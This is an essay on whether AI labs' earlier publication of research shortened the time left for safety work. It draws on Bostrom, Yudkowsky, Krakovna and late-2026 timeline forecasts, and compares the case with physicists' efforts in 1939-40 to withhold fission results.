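# Publication and secrecy in AI research, and the time left for safety work

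## What does it mean for AI research to close, and how much time is left?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developed as an open science. Researchers presented their results at conferences, posted papers online for free, and often released their code. Companies shared their work much as universities did. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as regularly publishing their latest work, and rated most leading developers as highly, though not maximally, open. The leading labs have since stopped publishing many of the methods behind their newest systems.

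AI labs had already published a good deal by the time they stopped sharing their research. If a much more capable future system depends on five discoveries, and four are published while one lab keeps the fifth secret, a rival that has read the four papers only has to work out the fifth. Some people concerned with AI safety fear that if the decisive findings are public before labs start to withhold them, secrecy has little left to protect, and that the early papers used up time that safety work needed.

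A *key insight* is a research finding without which nobody could build a much more capable system, or could do so only at far greater cost. In AI, most key insights probably meet this definition because they reduce cost. A rich lab could in principle do without a method that makes training ten times cheaper by buying ten times as many chips, but no lab could do without one that makes training ten thousand times cheaper. *Closure* is a decision by a lab, a field or a government to withhold research results that it would earlier have published. A weapons laboratory that has never published anything has therefore not closed in this sense.

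### What a rival can copy

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and AI agents, is a program that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or *weights*, which start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. The developer's computers then feed in passages of text, compare the model's guess at each next word (strictly, each token, which may be only a piece of a word) with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable. Over trillions of words the predictions become good, and predicting that much text well requires grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning.

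A later phase, post-training, makes the text predictor useful. The model attempts tasks, such as a programming job or a mathematics problem, and a person or another program grades the attempts. The computers adjust the weights again to make better-graded behaviour more likely. The finished model is a very large file of numbers.

Three ingredients go into that file: computing power, data and methods. Computing power means chips, the electricity to run them and the months they spend running. Data means the text and the graded tasks. Methods are everything the developers had to work out, including how to lay out the network, how large each adjustment should be, which data to mix in what proportion, and how to grade attempts so that the model gets better at the task and not merely at getting high grades. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and researchers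 call this improvement *algorithmic progress*. The ingredients can partly substitute for one another. For example, a method that halves the computation needed for a given result helps about as much as a second data centre of the same size.

Computing power, algorithms and data differ greatly in how easily they can be copied. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A competitor that wants the same data centres needs similar funding, as well as the chips and power stations, and it can't use a chip that is busy with another lab's training run. Knowledge of an algorithm is what economists call a non-rival good, as Bostrom points out: any number of people can use it at once, and passing it on costs almost nothing. Data falls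 in between, because a file is as easy to copy as a paper, but a lab has to share it first.

Bostrom notes that implementing someone else's idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even after disclosing it. He also cites economists who found that firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill needed to use other people's results. In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) wrote that a neural network's results can be hard to reproduce from the paper alone, because they depend so much on differences between computers and on tuning the hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training begins). A published method gives a head start to a lab that already has good engineers and a lot of chips, but it may be worth very little to anyone else.

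### Findings, code, weights and knowledge of capabilities

Bostrom treats openness as several separate quantities, each of which can be high or low, although people often call labs simply "open" or "closed". He distinguishes openness about six things: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. To show how far even the most open companies were from the maximum, he imagined a lab with webcams and microphones always on, so that outsiders could listen to the research meetings. Krakovna drew a coarser distinction between technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). Four things matter most to the question of what secrecy can still protect.

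Findings are ideas and the evidence that they work. They spread through people as well as papers. Bostrom considers the movement of staff and interns between companies an important way for ideas to spread, and a lab does not prevent this by ceasing to publish.

Krakovna thought code was more dangerous to share than papers or data because outsiders have trouble reconstructing it. But she did not want all code kept secret. A lab could publish the objective function, which specifies what the system is meant to achieve, and withhold the optimisation code that makes the system achieve it. Outsiders could then check what the system was for without being able to build it.

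Neither Bostrom's list nor Krakovna's has a separate entry for trained weights, the finished product, which is a sign of how much the technology has changed. Krakovna's worst case was a lab releasing all the code needed to run a very advanced system, so that anyone with enough computing power could start it and nobody could reliably shut it down. For a modern language model, that fear applies to releasing the weights, because the code without them is an untrained network, while anyone who has them avoids the cost of training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and the developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. The weights do not contain the training method, so a company can give away a model and still keep secret how it would train the next one.

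Knowledge of what a lab's systems can do is the easiest of the four to overlook, since it contains no instructions. Bostrom observes that it can still be valuable, because whoever learns first that an important technology has become feasible can profit from knowing it. Labs deliberately publish a lot of this knowledge. For example, Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, released the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the possible use of one of the lab's newest models in biological and chemical attacks, hacking and manipulation.

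A lab can make different choices about each object, and on different dates. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched a model named Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised its weights by 4 November. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed a test score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis that put the model ahead of recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The score was therefore public before anyone outside Moonshot could download the model. Outsiders have to guess at much of what labs share. Krakovna warned that it is rather difficult to verify how much of its technical information a company really shares, and this applies as much to labs that profess openness as to those that profess secrecy.

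### The remaining time, as of December 2026

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The *remaining time* is the calendar time from now until the first such system exists. The *lead time* is the time between when the first developer can build such a system and when the second can.

Suppose that one lab could build a transformative system in January 2029 and a second lab could do so in September 2029. Counted from December 2026, the remaining time is 25 months and the first lab's lead time is eight months. Speeding up both labs by six months would cut the remaining time to 19 months without changing the lead time, while speeding up only the second lab by six months would cut the lead time to two months without changing the remaining time. People who say there is "too little time for safety work" could mean either one. The lead time matters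 separately because the first lab can use it for testing and repairs without being overtaken.

Forecasters mostly predict narrower milestones than "transformative AI". The most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group whose members wrote a much-discussed scenario of rapid AI development. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman AI would within a decade have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. The group now works with a ladder of milestones:

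- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human research team in the world with no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is the nearest of the three to transformative AI.

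On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

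They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic, one of the leading labs, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which makes sense if speed-ups multiply, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then tried several ways of extending the trend to a Superhuman AI Researcher.

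| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the gain in research speed per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
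| Extension of staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the rows are not independent. They depend on METR's estimate, on what Anthropic has published about itself, or on what staff say about their own productivity. METR's estimate is also imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. The same conversion puts the part due to AI between about 1.2 and 2.4. In one version of the model, the forecasters tried 1.2 as the figure for May 2026. If that figure and the low end of the range are both right, AI's contribution has barely grown since the spring. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

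Their dates also move a lot. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and were somewhat more confident in them because their methods had improved. The dates moved again in November. Forecasts that can jump by a year or so in a single quarter are weak evidence for any particular month, though they are good evidence that informed people think the time is short.

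By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the lab's own work. It also found that AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. Writing code faster does not speed up research as a whole if people still have to steer most of the changes, or if experiments have to wait for chips.

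In an interview on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes the remark to the Financial Times. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so the situation may have changed since the October assessment. The assessment and the remark could also both be true of the same month, because AI can do a large share of the work at a lab whose overall pace has barely risen. Kavukcuoglu's remark included no measurement of that pace, so the October finding is better evidence of it. Neither statement contradicts METR's estimate, which was about Anthropic. One lab may be speeding up while another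 is not, which would affect both the lead time and the time remaining.

According to AI Forecast Ledger, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across all intellectual work, was two to three years away. That would mean late 2028 to late 2029. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will outdo top experts at almost everything by the end of 2027. If either milestone counts as transformative, these forecasts imply that between one and three years remain.

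## How could publishing results shorten the time for safety work?

If forecasts of one to three years are right, there is little time to make a powerful system safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers have been shortening that time by publishing their results. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI. He made this argument in September 2021, in an online chat with a group of mostly anonymous invitees.

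### Remaining time as a shared resource

Yudkowsky treated the remaining time as a shared resource, like the fish in a lake. A published result helps every developer, so it brings the first transformative system slightly closer. The researcher who publishes it is rewarded with reputation, salary and promotion, while everyone loses time. Researchers can all regret this and still publish, because anyone who keeps quiet falls behind colleagues who don't. Bostrom describes the same incentive from the employer's side. Talented young researchers want to show off their abilities, so a company that hopes to hire them has a reason to let them publish, whether or not it cares about scientific progress.

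The amount of time lost depends on how much a lab reveals. Yudkowsky listed five steps, each of which uses up more time than the one before and earns the researcher more prestige. On this *disclosure ladder*, a rival gains roughly the following:

1. From a quiet internal result, a rival gains nothing unless someone talks.
2. From an announcement or demonstration, it learns that the thing can be done.
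3. From a paper, it learns how.
4. From the code, it gets a working version of the method.
5. From the trained model, it gets the finished product.

Labs don't always go through the stages of disclosure in order. A company can release a model's weights without publishing a paper, which may help a rival's customers more than it helps the rival build a better model.

The other half of the argument concerns lead time. Yudkowsky expected that the owners of the first very powerful system could make it much more capable just by giving it more computing power. He also expected a long period in which doing so would be fatal, because nobody would yet have solved *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. During that period, the leading lab has to work on alignment without giving the system more computing power. It can safely wait only while nobody less careful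 can build the same thing.

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017, Yudkowsky (2022) expected the dangerous period to last at least a year. He called a project's resources adequate only if the project could get things done two years ahead of anyone else.

If the leading lab publishes freely until it is obvious that its system will scale all the way, almost all the prerequisites will be public by the time it stops. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky guessed, without a calculation, that a second group would then need about three more months, and he expected a third and a fourth to follow soon after. He thought the first three groups might all show restraint, but the fourth would go ahead. Even if the second group took twice as long as he guessed, there would not be time for a year of alignment work. A lab therefore has to stop publishing well before this looks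 necessary, when its researchers have the most to lose by stopping and can see the least reason to agree to it.

He proposed a modest remedy. He thought it futile to ask everyone to act against their own interests, so he wanted labs, and DeepMind in particular, to let researchers keep a discovery secret and still earn credit for it internally. He didn't think this would be enough, because he believed nobody knew how to align a powerful system, and a long lead wouldn't help a lab that didn't know how to use it.

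### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom had analyzed the consequences of openness four years before that chat and found more considerations on the other side. He judged openness by its effect on the control problem, which is close to what Yudkowsky calls alignment, and on the political problem of getting whoever controls advanced AI to use it for the common good.

Bostrom thought openness would probably speed up AI development, though this is uncertain. Companies invest in research partly because they can keep the profits, so a rule that forced all of them to share might reduce investment. A single lab that chooses to share more is more likely to speed up development. Faster development leaves less time to prepare, and safety research may fall further behind, since safety researchers already share most of their work and would gain less from a general increase in openness. However, Bostrom rated the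 whole effect as weak, because he expected a small increase in openness to change the field's pace only modestly.

He also pointed out that some moral views don't count the earlier arrival of advanced AI as a loss. Almost 1% of the people alive die each year. Someone who cares mainly about people living today, and who expects advanced AI to cut the death rate, has a reason to want it soon. Yudkowsky's shared resource is worth conserving only if the safety gained with each extra year outweighs the harm of waiting.

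Bostrom gave much more weight to competition. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI works. A team with rivals right behind it would lose its lead if it spent those six months. It would also lose its lead if it ran a safe but inferior system, for example one a hundred times slower than the unsafe version. And the more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

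Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have an AI superpower. Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check on humanity's behalf. Labs that share code may build systems with the same flaw, and those systems could then all fail in the same way.

His view of openness depends on what a lab shares. Openness about safety techniques seems to him "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about goals too, since competitors who expect to benefit from the leader's success have less reason to cut corners. He is more divided about capabilities, the second step of Yudkowsky's ladder. Publishing what a system can do helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also intensify the race.

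Outsiders might even help safety more than they help capability. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether a system works but much less about whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about its safety. Independent researchers could correct that bias if they have something to examine.

Bostrom also suggested that a lab could begin open and close later. If advanced AI is a long way off, anything published today will have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing it does little harm. This position is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning against what looks like the same policy, though they disagree about whether a lab will recognise the final stage early enough to act. According to the forecasts of late 2026, that stage has already begun, so the case for early openness no longer applies to new results. Bostrom saw other drawbacks in the plan. A lab that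 keeps the option of closing can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and if closing is harder than opening, a lab that starts open gives up an option it may later want.

### An illustration with five ingredients

This example uses invented numbers to show how the timing of a switch to secrecy affects the leading developer's lead time. A powerful system needs five ingredients, which developers must obtain one after another. The leader finds one every six months and finishes in month 30. A rival needs nine months to find an ingredient by itself, or one month to absorb a published one. The leader publishes each ingredient as soon as it finds it, until it switches to secrecy.

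| What the leader publishes | Rival finishes | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 45 | 15 months |
| The first ingredient | Month 43 | 13 months |
| The first two | Month 40 | 10 months |
| The first three | Month 37 | 7 months |
| The first four | Month 34 | 4 months |
| All five | Month 31 | 1 month |

If the leader withholds only the last ingredient, the rival absorbs the fourth by month 25 and then spends nine months finding the fifth. Publishing the first four therefore cuts the leader's lead from 15 months to four. If safety work takes Bostrom's six months, the leader can publish at most three ingredients and still have time for it. If the work takes a year, the minimum Yudkowsky expected, the leader can publish only one.

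Keeping an early result secret can also gain the leader nothing. Suppose the leader withholds the first ingredient and publishes the other four. The rival finds the first by month 9, is ready when the leader publishes the second in month 12, and finishes in month 31, just as it would have if the leader had published everything. This illustrates Bostrom's case for early openness, which is that a secret isn't worth keeping if rivals will work it out before it matters.

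The leader finishes in month 30 in every row, so publication has changed only its lead over the rival. But in practice other groups read the leader's papers, improve on them and publish too. Suppose this pooled work lets the leader find an ingredient every four months. It then finishes in month 20, leaving ten fewer months for safety work, and the rival finishes in month 21. If the leader keeps the fifth ingredient secret and works on it at its old pace, it finishes in month 22 and the rival in month 26. The rival's date may matter most for safety work, because a second and perhaps less careful developer can then build the system. The rival finishes in month 45 under full secrecy and in month 21 under full openness with pooled work.

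The example leaves out luck, which Bostrom includes in a small model of his own. In his model, each researcher finds any given key idea at random, at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, the chance that a lone researcher has a particular idea is *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and the chance of having all *k* ideas needed is *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* people, these chances rise to *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) and *q*^*k*.

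If success requires five ideas and the period is long enough that *ry* is 0.5, a lone researcher has a 39% chance of finding a given idea and less than a 1% chance of finding all five. For a team of three, the chances are 78% and 28%, so the team is about thirty times as likely to find all five. If four of the ideas are already public, the lone researcher has a 39% chance of completing the set and the team has a 78% chance, so the team is only twice as likely to succeed. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and its assumption that ideas arrive independently is doubtful, since one discovery often suggests the next. The model does explain why he thought openness could favour small groups if ideas, rather than hardware, turn out to be scarce.

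### Four premises

The argument for early closure needs at least four things to be true.

**Insights matter as well as computing power.** The example assumes that the rival needs ideas and always has enough chips. Measurements of algorithmic progress support this premise. They vary widely, but even the lowest one here is a large effect. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. An older estimate of threefold a year covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first phase of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16 to 60 times a year, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025, and included post-training.

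A single insight can also bring a large gain. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That equals nearly two years of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about one year if it improves sixfold. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* puts the gain at 10 to 50 times for large models. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer's advantage over the design it replaced keeps growing as models get larger. Publishing such a method therefore gives the most help to the rivals with the most chips, the ones a leading lab has most reason to worry about.

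The premise would fail if better methods came more or less automatically from buying more chips, for instance because researchers find them by running large numbers of experiments. A well-funded rival would then find the methods without the papers, and a poorly funded one couldn't use them, so keeping papers secret would achieve little. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing power spills over into algorithmic progress. But the model assumes this spillover, so the forecast can't show whether it is real.

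**Rivals would not soon find the same things anyway.** In the 2017 document, Yudkowsky wrote that when a researcher proposes keeping a result secret, somebody always objects that another group will publish a similar idea six months later. Suppose this is true of every ingredient in the example, so that the leader publishes nothing but someone else publishes each ingredient six months after the leader finds it. The rival then finishes in month 37, and the lead time is seven months. That is much shorter than 15 months, but still six months longer than if the leader published everything, and Bostrom's imagined control method needed six months. The objection therefore reduces the value of secrecy but does not eliminate it. It would be decisive if rediscovery took only weeks, or if rivals could learn nearly as much from a demonstration alone as from a paper. How long rediscovery really takes has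 to be judged from the historical record.

Yudkowsky doubted that a company could keep an idea secret if 150 employees, plus everyone with administrator access to the computers, knew it. Some would chat with outsiders over a beer, and others might copy the files once the stakes became obvious, so he wanted labs to share sensitive work only with staff who needed it. He thought leaked key ideas could let someone else build a dangerous system with 10% of the labour. In the example, 10% of nine months is about 27 days, roughly the month the rival needs to absorb a paper, so a leak would do about as much damage as publication.

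In one respect, a leak could shorten the time for safety work more than publishing would. A lab that publishes knows that its rivals are close. If its secrets leak instead, it may believe that it still has a 15-month lead and start a year of safety work that it doesn't have time to finish.

A lab that gains time through secrecy may not spend it on safety. A company that is 15 months ahead could use that time to sell its product or to get further ahead. Yudkowsky made secrecy only one of six conditions for a trustworthy project. Others include a commitment to the common good and somebody in technical control who understands how hard alignment is. By his account, a lab that meets the secrecy condition but fails the others would build the dangerous system in private.

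Closure can also slow the safety work. In the example, closing after one ingredient instead of three lengthens the lead from seven months to 13. But if losing outside researchers' help stretches the safety work from six months to 14, the lab no longer has time to finish it and is worse off for having closed early. The premise would also fail if openness reduced the pressure to race, as it might if every developer expected to share in the winner's gains.

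### From voluntary silence to a ban on research

If one lab stops publishing early, the others can still go on. MIRI now argues for a treaty. Its draft agreement of November 2025 would have the United States and China, and later other countries, halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. By 2025, about thirty models had exceeded ten times that many. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored facilities. Article VIII would bar signatories from conducting, assisting or encouraging any research that the treaty's technical body prohibits, and from sharing the results.

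The research ban exists because limits on hardware become less effective as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, one chip can do after about two and a half years what took 16 at the start. If it falls sixfold a year, this takes about a year and a half. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that inspectors might be unable to monitor them. Another advance as large as the transformer could remove much of the safety margin at once, with little warning.

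A treaty of this kind would depend less on the luck Yudkowsky describes than voluntary closure does. Independent rediscovery matters less if other groups are barred from doing the same research. The draft's backers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, few enough for governments to watch. They also call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

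## Have other fields closed before their decisive results were public?

MIRI's draft treaty would have states stop researchers from sharing dangerous results. Nuclear physicists once did something similar among themselves. In the spring of 1939, a few of them tried and failed to keep work that pointed towards an atomic bomb out of the journals. They tried again in 1940 and succeeded, a year and a half before the United States entered the Second World War.

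In nuclear fission, a neutron (one of the two kinds of particle in an atom's nucleus) strikes a uranium nucleus, which splits in two and releases energy. If each split also frees two neutrons that split two more nuclei, the number of splits doubles at every step. After about 81 steps, this *chain reaction* has used up a kilogram of uranium. Whether it can happen depends on how many neutrons each split frees and how many of those are lost without splitting another nucleus. Most of the results that physicists debated keeping secret were measurements of these two numbers.

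### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He didn't know which element would sustain one, but he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning that the idea might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

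Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he was after money.

Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for MIRI to find out whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. It says it is unclear whether he wanted the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and that it did neither. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted the military's attention. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), he told Grace that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. Wellerstein also thought officials had good reason to ignore an idea that depended on a nuclear reaction nobody had seen.

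### The first attempt, in 1939

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium, and Hahn published almost immediately. Szilard's secret lost its value within weeks. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

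Szilard, who was also in New York by then, asked Fermi to keep fission work quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a bomb he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the bomb would work and acting accordingly.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He added that physicists in New York might agree to hold back results, and that he would send a cable if they did. He sent no cable for weeks. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had given up the idea. "We simply published," recalled Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot-Curie's two close collaborators. Their paper in *Nature* in mid-March showed that fission releases neutrons.

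Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University had just found the same thing, and estimated that each split freed about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for secrecy. Fermi hated the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers.

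Then news of the French paper arrived, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the figure that mattered, the number of neutrons released per fission. He also thought the French would have to agree to secrecy if they alone kept publishing, since the Americans would see French results without sharing their own.

On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on the group's behalf with a more careful plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Within days, two prominent British physicists backed the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The editor of the *Physical Review* and a Washington group studying neutrons from fission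 also joined. Even Niels Bohr, who doubted that fission could make a devastating bomb or that anyone could keep it secret, drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

The French still refused. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. He and his colleagues feared that less scrupulous rivals would publish first, making it harder for them to raise money for research on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

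An American news service made things worse by mistakenly reporting that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery in February. That group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, which come from the fragments after the split and have little bearing on whether a bomb will work. But the French concluded that the important facts were already leaking out in America. Szilard cabled to correct the error, and Joliot-Curie replied, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now".

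Columbia released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French paper, which reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). It persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, physicists and chemists wrote to the education ministry and the war office, and the paper may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union.

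Weart judges that the plan very nearly succeeded. It certainly came close to winning everyone's agreement, but I would not infer that it came as close to keeping the bomb secret.

A February press release had already mentioned an explosive chain reaction in its headline and quoted Fermi on it. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939. Few physicists thought hard about it, because they expected the next generation to build the weapon, if anyone did. The pact could therefore have hidden only a measurement. Hiding it might still have gained some time, since few laboratories were equipped to repeat it and only those in Paris and New York were then trying.

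### The second attempt, in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States, which was still neutral, continued.

Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a long paper arguing that a nuclear reactor, a device that runs a chain reaction at a steady rate, could probably work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor not to print it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He thought it unfair to ask this of young physicists without compensation, and suggested that a special fund add to their salaries. Yudkowsky has made a similar proposal, that labs reward researchers for discoveries they keep secret. The government's uranium committee was no help. In April an admiral sitting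 in on one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

The next secret concerned graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei, while absorbing hardly any of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is cheap and plentiful, and that spring Anderson and Fermi measured its absorption and found it very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, had second thoughts about publishing and asked him to keep it secret.

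In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. In it he pointed out that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, which should also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own reactor paper was secret, hinting at an official policy that did not exist, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

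Szilard could not reach everyone in time. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile found a better method than asking authors one at a time. He had got himself made chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers related to fission. His committee let the harmless ones through and circulated the rest to a short list of researchers. He told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few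 weeks, without any government involvement, the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission.

Breit kept the arrangement attractive by protecting scientists' credit for their discoveries. The discoverers of plutonium used it in 1941. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, they submitted their letters to the *Physical Review*, which printed them in 1946 with the dates it had received them.

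The war had also changed people's minds. The physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan "as recently as six months ago." By then, German troops were chasing the remains of the French army, and American physicists feared a German bomb, though Germany was not close to one. The physicists who founded the secrecy system had expected it to be temporary, but Wellerstein told Grace that it gradually turned into civilian government secrecy and then, by 1943, into military secrecy.

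### What was public when the field closed

By the end of June 1940, anyone could read that an atomic bomb might be possible, but the most useful facts about how to make one were harder to find.

| Finding | In print by the end of June 1940? | Who else worked it out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons split uranium | Yes, from early 1939 | Everyone could read it |
| Each split frees two or more neutrons | Yes, from spring 1939 | Everyone could read it |
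| The rare isotope uranium-235 is the part that splits readily | Yes, from 1939 | Everyone could read it |
| Neutrons turn uranium into neptunium | Yes, from 15 June 1940 | German scientists, who published in 1942 |
| A reactor should work with the right moderator | Szilard withheld his calculations | French, German and Soviet physicists, by early 1940 |
| Graphite absorbs few enough neutrons | Fermi withheld his measurement | Soviet physicists, who published in 1940 |
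| Reactors can make plutonium for a bomb | Turner withheld his paper | German scientists in July 1940, British ones in early 1941 |
| Kilograms of uranium-235, not tons, are enough for a bomb | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told only the British government | Soviet physicists, in 1941 |

The papers already in print were enough to alert a careful reader. In February 1941 the Soviet physicist V. A. Maslov urged the defence commissar to organise work on atomic weapons. His *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* based the case on recent research papers, most of them published abroad.

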